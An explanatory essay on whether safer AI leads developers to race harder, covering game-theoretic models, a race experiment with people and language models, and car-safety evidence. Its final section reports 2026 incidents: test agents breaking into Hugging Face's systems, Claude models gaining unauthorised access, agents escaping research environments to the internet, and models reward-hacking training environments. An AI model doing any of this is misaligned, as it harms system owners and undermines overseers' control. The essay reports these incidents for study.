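Under the share rule, a company can easily beat a rival that has almost no performance, so neither stays at zero. Each chooses a performance of S/2 until it reaches the ceiling, and up to that point the added performance exactly cancels the safety gain. Under the gap rule, a small lead brings only a small advantage. Both companies stay at zero while S is below 10 and jump to the ceiling when S passes 10, so a modest safety gain at that point causes a large rise in risk. At the ceiling, the two rules give the same result, and further safety work lowers the risk.

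The other assumption, that a safety improvement works at every level of performance, also matters for a single developer. Suppose w is 1 and safety work rises from 2 to 4. If the improvement protects systems of any capability, Trammell's laboratory raises its capability from 1 to 3, and the probability of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. If it protects only systems with a capability of up to 1, the laboratory stays at 1 and the probability rises to 0.78. Many real safety measures may be limited in this way, since a method that controls today's systems might fail on much more capable ones.

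That is a good reason to expect net rises to be less common than the simplest models suggest, but it is weaker when a developer is deploying nothing. If the laboratory starts at S = 1, it deploys nothing and survival is certain. If an improvement then raises S to 2, but only for systems with a capability of up to 0.5, the laboratory deploys a system with a capability of 0.5 and the chance of survival falls to 0.78. Stafford and colleagues' race shows that a net rise doesn't require smooth curves or a special formula for winning either. In that race, a small improvement can move a state from waiting to implementing, or from a weaker version to a stronger one, and the rival may follow.

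## Does safer AI bring deployment forward and weaken agreements to slow down?

A developer that would rather wait may deploy early because it expects its rival to do so, which economists call preemption. In such a race, a safety improvement may bring deployment forward, and it may also give the rivals less reason to keep an agreement to wait.

### Deploying before the rival does

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two developers who could each deploy a technology worth V. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the technology is safe, and the other developer, the follower, gets a share S of its value. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each developer D. Their expected payoffs are:

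Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A follower suffers from the leader's disaster as much as the leader does, so the expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines and cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be.

A planner maximizing the two developers' combined payoff would count the disaster twice and deploy only if V were above (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. The table gives both thresholds for a winner-takes-all race (S = 0), with I = 1 and D = 10. The middle column gives the value above which a developer would gain by deploying even if its rival never did.

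| Chance that the technology is safe (π) | Leading beats following | Deploying alone beats nobody deploying | Deployment raises the joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | V above 2 | V above 12 | V above 22 |
| 0.9 | V above 1.11 | V above 2.22 | V above 3.33 |

If the technology is worth 1.5, neither developer wants to lead when π is 0.5. When π is 0.9, each would rather lead than follow, so one of them deploys. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 10 percent, and the joint payoff falls from zero to −1.65. If the technology is worth 3, a developer deploys at either value of π. Increasing π from 0.5 to 0.9 then cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to 10 percent and raises the joint payoff from −9.5 to −0.3.

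Safety affects the private threshold only because the leader collects V only if the technology works, so a safer technology is worth more to the leader. Making a disaster less severe does not change the threshold. If D falls from 10 to 5, deployment comes no sooner and a disaster does less harm. Lowering the price of safety measures brings deployment forward without making the technology less dangerous. If I consists of that price and the price halves, the private threshold at π = 0.5 falls from 2 to 1.

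The jump from 0.5 to 0.9 also makes the improvement look better than it is, because safety usually improves bit by bit. In the paper, π is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research progresses. Suppose V stays at 1.5. A developer then deploys as soon as π reaches two thirds, without waiting for 0.9. That takes 11 years if λ is 0.1 a year, and five and a half if λ is twice that. The chance of disaster is one third in both cases, so faster safety research only brings deployment forward. The planner would wait until the chance of disaster had fallen to 2.3 percent, which takes about 38 years in the first case and 19 in the second.

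### When waiting is still an option

The disaster term cancels only if somebody will deploy. *Strategic Preemption* defends this assumption by modelling a race already under way, in which each developer assumes its rival will accelerate. If both could wait, they would compare deploying with an outcome in which nobody deploys, and D would matter a great deal.

Between the first two thresholds in the table, the developers are then in a stag hunt, so each would hold if it trusted the other to do so. This range runs from 2 to 12 at π = 0.5, but only from 1.11 to 2.22 at π = 0.9. A technology worth 3 is within the first range but above the second, and a developer that deploys it alone expects to lose 4.5 at π = 0.5 and to gain 0.7 at π = 0.9. The improvement in safety therefore breaks an agreement that the developers could have kept out of self-interest, even though deployment still lowers their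 joint payoff.

But the improvement also makes a failed agreement much less harmful. The developers together lose 0.3 from the safer technology if the agreement would have held without it, but gain 9.2 if the agreement would have failed. They are therefore better off without the improvement only if the agreement had a more than 97 percent chance of holding. Counting harm to outsiders lowers that threshold, but never below 80 percent, because the improvement cuts the chance of disaster after deployment to a fifth of what it was.

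Developers could also agree to share the prize. If the follower gets a large enough part of V, developers have less reason to hurry, and the private threshold rises to the planner's. In the example, the follower needs 45 percent of V at π = 0.5 and 33 percent at π = 0.9, so the winner gives up less as the technology becomes safer.

Developers have a stronger incentive to deploy first if they trust their own safety work more than their rival's. Suppose a developer believes that its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 80 percent. Letting the rival go first would add 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which the developer loses 10, for an expected loss of 1. That equals the whole cost of deploying, so the developer would rather lead if the technology were worth anything. If it shared its safety methods with the rival and both systems became 90 percent likely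 to be safe, the technology would again have to be worth more than 1.11 for the developer to prefer to lead.

### Lower danger and faster safety research

In that model, one irreversible act ends the game. Fudenberg and Koh instead let two firms speed up, slow down or stop at any time, so each can respond to the other. Their result depends on whether a safety improvement makes it less dangerous to exceed the level that safety research can handle, or raises that level.

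At full speed, a firm's capability grows by 1 per period, while the safety threshold rises at a slower rate g. Above the threshold, the rate of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate β for each unit of its rival's.

Suppose for simplicity that the disaster rate is constant above the threshold, and that both firms start at the threshold. If both race instead of pacing (keeping level with the threshold), their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the disaster rate is below that difference in growth rates, each firm earns more when both race. Either firm can break a pacing arrangement and be sure of earning at least as much as in a joint race, so no such arrangement lasts when the disaster rate is this low.

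If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm can avoid danger for a time by slowing to the pace of the threshold while it is ahead, but it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. It therefore keeps racing unless the disaster rate is higher than (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. These results assume that firms respond only to current positions. When the danger varies with distance, a suitable average of the disaster rate replaces the single rate.

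Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress. A firm that secretly races builds a lead before its rival finds out and responds. The table applies their formulas with α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3 per period. The last column gives the longest discovery delay at which the firms can still sustain pacing.

| Disaster rate above the threshold | Speed of the threshold (g) | Equilibrium when progress is visible | Longest delay that permits pacing |
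|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | Pacing | Any |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 periods |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 periods |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Racing | None |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | Racing or pacing | 0.40 periods |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | Pacing | Any |

In the first four rows, restraint becomes harder as the technology becomes safer. At a rate of 1.2, the firms pace themselves and no disaster happens. At 0.4, they race, with a 33 percent chance of disaster in the first period alone. Even while pacing is still possible, safer AI can make an agreement depend on faster monitoring. When the rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6, pacing works only if each firm discovers its rival's progress about seven times as quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies could help firms learn of each other's progress sooner.

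The last three rows show the opposite effect. The danger above the threshold stays the same, but the threshold rises faster, and the outcome changes from racing to pacing.

In the proofs, the two kinds of progress differ in which firms they help. Reducing the danger above the threshold speed helps only firms that race, because firms that pace themselves run no risk. Raising the threshold speed helps both kinds of firm.

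To find which kind gains more, suppose g rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Racing firms then move beyond the threshold half as fast, and their extra growth from racing also halves. Racing therefore becomes more attractive only if the average danger along its path falls by more than half. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each further step beyond the threshold adds no more danger than the step before, so halving the distance cuts the danger by at most half. Racing firms are also likelier to survive, which gives the later, more dangerous part of the race more weight in the average. The average danger therefore falls by at most half, and pacing becomes easier to sustain, or at least no harder.

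That assumption may not hold for AI. A system slightly beyond what researchers understand might be nearly harmless, and one far beyond it extremely dangerous. For example, if the disaster rate is 12 times the square of the distance and the other numbers above stay the same, the payoffs are about 0.400 from joint pacing and 0.398 from joint racing when g is 0.5, and 0.444 and 0.452 when g is 0.75. In this case, faster safety progress makes racing the better option for the firms. Even under the original assumption, if the danger rises slowly enough in proportion to distance, racing remains an equilibrium however close the threshold's speed comes to the firms' own.

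The disaster rate also determines whether the firms themselves lose when pacing breaks down. At a rate of 0.9, each firm gets 0.400 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, so firms that end up racing would both be better off pacing. At 0.4, racing gives each firm 0.417 and both prefer it, so an agreement to pace would have to protect other people at the firms' expense. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as harm from a disaster. Firms that cared about wider losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

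### A pause between two states

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. They hold the risk from racing fixed at 15 percent, but their formulas can show what happens when racing becomes safer.

Let s be the chance that a state which wins by racing avoids catastrophe, and C the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win. Racing against a state that has paused multiplies the odds of winning by e^B, where B measures the speed gained by racing. For two equally capable states in a race where losing is worth nothing, racing is dominant if C is below

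(1 − e^(−B))/(2(1 − s)) − 1,

and pausing is dominant if C is above

s(e^B − 1)/(2(1 − s)) − 1.

Between these values, each state wants to match the other, so a mutual pause is possible but depends on trust.

Roussel and colleagues assume that safer racing is slower. They set B at (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. This assumption may fit a state that adds more checks to its programme, but it doesn't fit a state that acquires a safety method with no effect on speed. The next table compares the two cases, with σ = 0.1. In each of the last two columns, the first number is the cost below which both states race, and the second is the cost above which both pause.

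| Chance of catastrophe from racing | Safer racing is slower | Safer racing is just as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32 |
| 1% | 3.8 and 4.2 | 38 and 171 |

Suppose both states think a catastrophe would be six times as bad as a safe win would be good. At a 15 percent risk, they could agree to pause if they trusted each other. If safety checks cut the risk to 5 percent but slow down any state that races, pausing becomes each state's best choice whatever the other does, and they no longer need trust. If a method achieves the same reduction without slowing them, racing becomes each state's best choice whatever the other does, and the agreement collapses. Safety researchers usually want to eliminate the loss of speed, known as the safety tax, but in this example the pause depends on it.

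The change is smaller when one state was already racing. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both make the same choice, and C is 3. If a win by racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader pauses while the other state races in the hope of overtaking it. The racing state wins only 38 percent of the time, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 5.7 percent. If the risk from racing falls to 5 percent with no loss of speed, the leader races too. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 5 percent, so most of the safety gain is lost.

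C matters much more in this model than D does in *Strategic Preemption*, because a state that pauses here may still win and its pause can prevent a catastrophe, while the follower in the preemption model can do neither. The two models therefore give different results for warning shots, which are accidents bad enough to alarm people but not to destroy the developers. In *Strategic Preemption*, such an accident doesn't slow the race unless it leads to new rules on liability or on sharing the prize. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it could make a pause worthwhile by leading states to expect more harm from losing control.

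Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes since 2023 as evidence that this perceived cost is already rising. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against a victory, or how confident they are that they could race safely. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

### What makes laboratories hurry

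In his model of laboratories approaching superhuman AI, Gan separates three sources of pressure to deploy early. He asks how much one more month of delay must reduce a laboratory's cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, before the laboratory accepts the delay.

For N laboratories, the required reduction is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is now the prize as a share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, the total is about 8.3 percent a month.

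| Source of pressure | Formula | Size per month |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards are worth less | r | 0.25% |
| Each laboratory ignores most of the danger it adds | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| A head start helps it win the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |

Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the laboratories would wait the extra month for a reduction of just 0.25 percent. The second source disappears because the rule includes the danger to every laboratory, and the third disappears because no laboratory gains a head start when all of them wait.

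These sizes are less certain than they look because they depend on the model's assumptions. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chooses κ so that the model reproduces this. The contest part is the remainder after the other two parts are subtracted from the total. In a version where a full-speed race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the same procedure gives a total of 1.7 percent a month, with about 1 percentage point coming from the contest.

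The share of the danger attributed to the contest also depends on which pressure is removed first. In the 75 percent case, racing raises the chance of catastrophe 69 percentage points above its level under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of that gap. If laboratories already take full account of the danger their own research adds, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of it. The two pressures strengthen each other because a laboratory that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to a head start. In the 25 percent case, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second.

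Gan's model also estimates how much sooner laboratories finish when AI is safer. Suppose each month of safety research produces 25 percent more knowledge. If the laboratories kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In the model, however, they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that they finish in about 17 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe is 66 percent. Their response therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk. For the larger improvements that Gan tests, it cancels between 26 and 34 percent. When safety research becomes twice as productive, the laboratories finish in 14.6 months with a 44 percent chance of catastrophe.

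This is much milder than the result in which deployment always came at the same level of risk. The laboratories in Gan's model are already racing hard and can't speed up much more, and they can't cut their own safety effort. Changes in research shares also change the arrival date less than proportionally.

Coordinated laboratories also speed up. When safety research is 25 percent more productive, the best common rule raises the share spent on capability research from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, which shortens the period from 69 months to about 58. The chance of catastrophe falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. Earlier deployment does not prove that safety improvements have made a race worse, since a safer technology can be worth having sooner. The planner's threshold also fell along with the developers' in the preemption example.

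A voluntary agreement would still be hard to keep, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again from the pace set by the common rule. If only one laboratory kept to that pace, its two rivals would cut their research shares only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction a binding rule would bring.

### More laboratories in the race

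Cheaper safety measures may also let more developers compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies competition among AI developers that make their decisions only once. According to Gan, the paper finds that dividing the industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This would make splitting up the industry dangerous even if it brought in no new money or computers.

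Gan considers a different change, in which each new laboratory brings its own computing power. He first assumes that adding laboratories doesn't change the total danger at a given pace, which isolates the effect on incentives.

| Laboratories | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
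| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

If a cheaper safety measure let a third laboratory compete with two others, completion would come almost ten months sooner. Making safety research 25 percent more productive changes the completion date by only about one month. The measure would have to reduce the danger a great deal to make up for the extra competitor.

However, each laboratory's incentive to hurry does not necessarily keep growing as more laboratories join. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, the part of the pressure that comes from the contest peaks at three laboratories in Gan's example, and each laboratory may slow down as more join. The total danger still rises in every case he calculates, up to five laboratories. New entrants can therefore raise the danger either by making every laboratory hurry or by adding danger of their own.

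## What do experiments and other risky activities show?

The models differ on how strongly rivals would react to reduced danger. In some, a small safety gain starts a race, while in Gan's model the laboratories cancel only about a quarter of the gain. Researchers have tested people's reactions in a simplified AI race played for money. Economists also have several decades of evidence from car safety, on ordinary roads and on racetracks, where drivers compete for a prize.

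### People in an AI race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 340 of them finished. Each person played a company in a technological race against one other participant. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time and then saw what the other had done. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount:

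| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100, worth £2, and tied players split it. But a winner, and only a winner, could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the payoffs from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

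As before, two players who always play safe expect 59 each, and two who always play unsafe each expect 68 times the chance of no setback. Two unsafe players therefore expect more than two safe players only if the maximum risk is below about 13 percent. The last column shows how often people played unsafe from the second round onwards.

| Maximum setback risk | Each gets if both always play safe | Each gets if both always play unsafe | Unsafe choices |
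|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found no difference, although the evolutionary model predicts that unsafe play nearly disappears as the level rises from 60 to 90 percent.

People did play unsafe about 8 percentage points more often at 10 percent than at 60 percent. If each player must pick one kind of development for the whole race, moving from 60 to 10 percent changes the type of game. At 60 percent the race is a stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the rival. A player gets 59 by playing safe versus 48.6 by playing unsafe if the rival is safe, and 5.4 versus 27.2 if the rival is unsafe. At 10 percent, playing unsafe is better whatever the rival does. This simple theory allows unsafe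 play to jump from 0 to 100 percent of choices. The actual change was much smaller, partly because more than half of all choices were already unsafe.

If we multiply the maximum setback risk in each version by the share of unsafe choices, the average player's risk was about 51 percent in the most dangerous version, 33 percent in the middle one and 6.4 percent in the safest. If people in the safest version had behaved like those in the middle one, their risk would have been 5.6 percent. Their extra risk-taking therefore cancelled only about 3 percent of the reduction in risk between those two versions.

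The design left little room for a larger offset, because the risk of a setback could not exceed 10 percent in the safest version. Net risk could have risen only between the 90 and 60 percent versions. It would have risen from 51 to 60 percent if players had responded to the lower maximum by always playing unsafe, but it fell to 33 percent.

Even the 8-point difference is uncertain. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that the first players had not behaved as predicted. About 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, other characteristics, and the influence of paired players on each other. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a somewhat larger difference.

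### Copying a rival and falling behind

A rival's last move predicted people's choices better. The odds that a player chose unsafe development more than doubled if the rival had just done so. This fits the worry that one developer's decision to deploy can lead others to follow. But it doesn't prove that the rival's move caused the response, because both players' choices depended on what had happened earlier in the race.

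The evidence is weaker that falling behind, the effect in the paper's title, makes players more likely to play unsafe. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to play unsafe again. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need a new test.

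The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to play unsafe. Since only winners could suffer a setback, a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payoffs from unsafe rounds at almost no risk. A lagging AI developer would not have this protection, because its system could fail even while the developer was behind.

### Language models in the same race

A follow-up from August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played against itself. Over the first five rounds, their shares of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. The paper breaks the rates down by level of risk for five of the models. The table rounds them to whole percentages:

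| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The three Gemini models took more risks as the game became safer, but the two GPT models showed no such trend. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sudden switch that the theory predicts. It played unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Since it played unsafe in 33 percent of decisions overall, it must also have played mostly safe at 60 percent risk. For this model, cutting the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 10 percent would therefore raise the actual chance from near zero to about 10 percent. This is more than full risk compensation,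 although each player's expected payoff would still rise from about 59 to 61.

None of these models is a good stand-in for people. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but arrived at it differently. In a program trained to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The models' play was also less varied. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns, and people's races included all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's included only two.

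Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, willingness to gamble in a separate task was almost unrelated to unsafe play. The results of such simulations may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt more than how rivals respond to danger.

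A model may also play the game without understanding it. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent about how a move changes the state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. The larger models may do better, but the researchers don't report the same test for them.

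### Car safety on ordinary roads

Peltzman's 1975 study examined the safety equipment that US regulators had begun to require in new cars. As Peltzman explains in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, a research assistant estimated how many people would have died without the rules, compared this with the number who did die, and found no benefit. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, fewer people inside cars died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did. Peltzman suggested that drivers had started to drive more aggressively because they were less likely to die in a crash.

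That would be a full offset, with much of the harm shifting from drivers to outsiders. But the result depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the rules. Critics found many errors in the data, and Peltzman's model failed to predict death rates even for the years before the rules.

Later studies mostly found much smaller effects. When the Canadian province of Newfoundland began to enforce a seat-belt law, belt use rose from 16 to 77 percent. Researchers measured drivers' speed, following distance, and behavior at amber lights and left turns, and compared the changes with those in Nova Scotia, which had no such law at the time. The only notable difference was that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways, the opposite of risk compensation. A large US study in 2003 also found no evidence that wearing seat belts changed how people drove, and concluded that seat-belt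 laws clearly save lives. Across many kinds of safety measures, compensation appears to occur but usually cancels less than half of the gain.

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell warns against reading too much into studies that find no risk compensation. He points out that people would surely drive more carefully if a spike on the steering wheel pointed at their chests. He also argues that drivers may need years to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits, so a study that ends soon after a new rule could miss the response. But US road deaths per person fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, mostly because of vehicle safety standards, so drivers did not cancel the whole gain even with decades to adjust.

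How drivers respond to a safety measure may depend on whether they can feel its effect. A Munich taxi fleet fitted anti-lock brakes to some of its cars and left otherwise identical cars with ordinary brakes. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed at least as often as the others. A driver notices better brakes at every junction and can use them to go faster, whereas a seat belt makes no difference until there is a crash.

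Drivers may also take more risks when an accident costs them less. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 US states and Washington, D.C., from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. They found that insurance led to more traffic deaths. Insurance doesn't make a crash less dangerous, so this is moral hazard. Insurance here resembles the backup system that led developers to drop protection in the three-choice game.

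### Drivers who race for a prize

NASCAR, the main US stock-car racing series, more closely resembles a contest between AI developers. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, argued that researchers had struggled to find risk compensation on ordinary roads mainly because accident statistics combine many different drivers and conditions, so they used NASCAR records from 1972 to 1993. Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that they could follow the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as the cars became safer. The drivers became more reckless and had more accidents, but this offset only part of the safety gain, and total injuries still fell.

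Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied the period when NASCAR introduced a compulsory head-and-neck restraint. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased, as did the danger to spectators and pit crews. The restraint greatly reduced drivers' own risk from aggressive driving, so a regulator who counted only drivers would call it a great success. A full assessment would have to weigh that benefit against the increased danger to others.

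Andrew Maness estimated the size of the response using 662 races from 1994 to 2013. He found that a 10 percent improvement in driver safety raised recklessness by up to 3.8 percent, as Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) reports. If injuries rise in proportion to recklessness, a driver's risk would still fall by about 6.6 percent, so the added recklessness would cancel roughly a third of the gain. Maness also estimated that the restraint, energy-absorbing track walls and a safer car design together increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6 percent.

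The largest estimate comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, a full offset. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance of dying in a crash than to changes in safety overall. By contrast, the simplest preemption model implied that making a disaster less severe wouldn't bring deployment forward at all. But a racing driver can avoid most of the danger by slowing down, while a developer in that model expects its rival to deploy anyway.

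### How much of this is due to competition?

Trammell thinks racing drivers compensate more for safety measures than ordinary drivers do because a little extra speed can win a race, so fear of a crash keeps them well below the speed they would otherwise choose. Ordinary drivers save only a few minutes by speeding, so they already drive at close to the speed they would choose without that fear. If this plausible explanation is correct, AI developers would resemble racing drivers only when danger is holding them back.

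The evidence doesn't isolate competition, though. Racing drivers also differ from other motorists in skill, knowledge of their equipment and appetite for risk. Better data could explain part of the gap too, because a modest response visible in race records might disappear in national accident statistics. Munich's taxi drivers seem to have cancelled the whole benefit of better brakes without racing, while NASCAR drivers cancelled only part of the benefit of their safety improvements. Competition therefore seems neither necessary for a full offset nor enough to produce one. A better test would compare the same drivers in races with large and small prizes, before and after a safety improvement.

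The AI race experiment can't settle this either, because every player had a rival and the same prize. It also leaves out much of what could make cheaper safety harmful. Players couldn't hold or pay for protection, and the researchers varied the danger of unsafe play, not the price of avoiding it. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so there was no shared disaster. In NASCAR, the restraint was compulsory, so drivers didn't decide whether to buy it. A crash there may injure several people, but it doesn't end the sport for everyone.

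All of these studies also concern individuals, most of whom decided within seconds or minutes. An AI company may take months to decide on a release, and its managers answer to investors, customers and regulators. These differences could make a company more careful than a person playing for £2, or more responsive to a small competitive advantage.

Researchers could test the basic game more directly by having pairs of players play it for money, with the same prize of 100 and advantage of 0.3, and charging one group 35 to deploy and another group 25. If the theory is right, both players in each pair would hold in the first group and deploy in the second. Researchers could add a shared disaster by replacing part of the cost with a small chance that both players lose everything. They could also recruit both volunteers and managers who make release decisions, to see whether experience makes the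 difference in deployment between the two cost groups larger or smaller.

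## Are AI developers holding back enough for the effect to matter?

Safer AI can lead developers to take more risks only if danger was making them hold back. In 2024, a commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* saw no "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers weren't giving up much of what they could achieve by ignoring safety, and thought there might never be any. They might build AI at nearly full speed until they either succeeded or caused a catastrophe. In that case, added risk-taking wouldn't offset the benefits of safety work.

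Trammell agreed that developers weren't showing much restraint at the time but thought this had a good chance of changing. The systems of the day were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so developers gave up little because of safety concerns. They would have more to fear from more powerful systems, and would give up more by holding them back.

### Pauses and limited releases in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

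OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. The table lists the year's main pauses, based on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

| What stopped | For how long | What changed before it resumed |
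|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its training environments | About a month, from April | Staff rebuilt the review process and repaired faulty environments |
| OpenAI: some frontier training | Two weeks, after the July break-in | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| OpenAI: one large training run | Until August 28 | Stricter safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer | A program that detects escape attempts (some environments stayed off) |
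| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | Repairs to flaws that its own agents had found |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Work on security and alignment continues |

The companies say they added new safeguards before each restart. In September, OpenAI said it would not resume training until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents reached the live internet by exploiting unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found before it resumed training.

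OpenAI also limited the release of its new model, Astra. It judged that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. After several weeks of work on safeguards, OpenAI decided that Astra was safe enough and released it on September 3, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. But OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first, and to include more people who defend computer systems later.

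OpenAI's figures for Astra help show how much extra danger a safeguard can offset. In tests that tried to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share it failed to refuse was therefore 8.5 percent, down from 41 percent. If Astra did as well in ordinary use, misuse would cause less harm than before unless people tried it almost five times as often, or each success did almost five times as much damage. A model that is much better at hacking might well enable that much more damage, which is a good reason to restrict access as well as train the model to refuse.

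Not every pause in the table is the kind of restraint the models describe. Anthropic's April freeze dealt with training environments where models could earn rewards by cheating. A model that learns to cheat is also a worse product, so Anthropic had a reason to fix the environments even if it feared no disaster. OpenAI's limits on hacking abilities and Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model are better examples. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably erased much of its several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

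Trammell's prediction therefore looks right, at least for some capabilities at some companies. Developers seem to hold back most when a system could do serious harm soon after release, as with hacking. For most other uses, customers get the new models, so developers are withholding less that safer methods would allow them to release.

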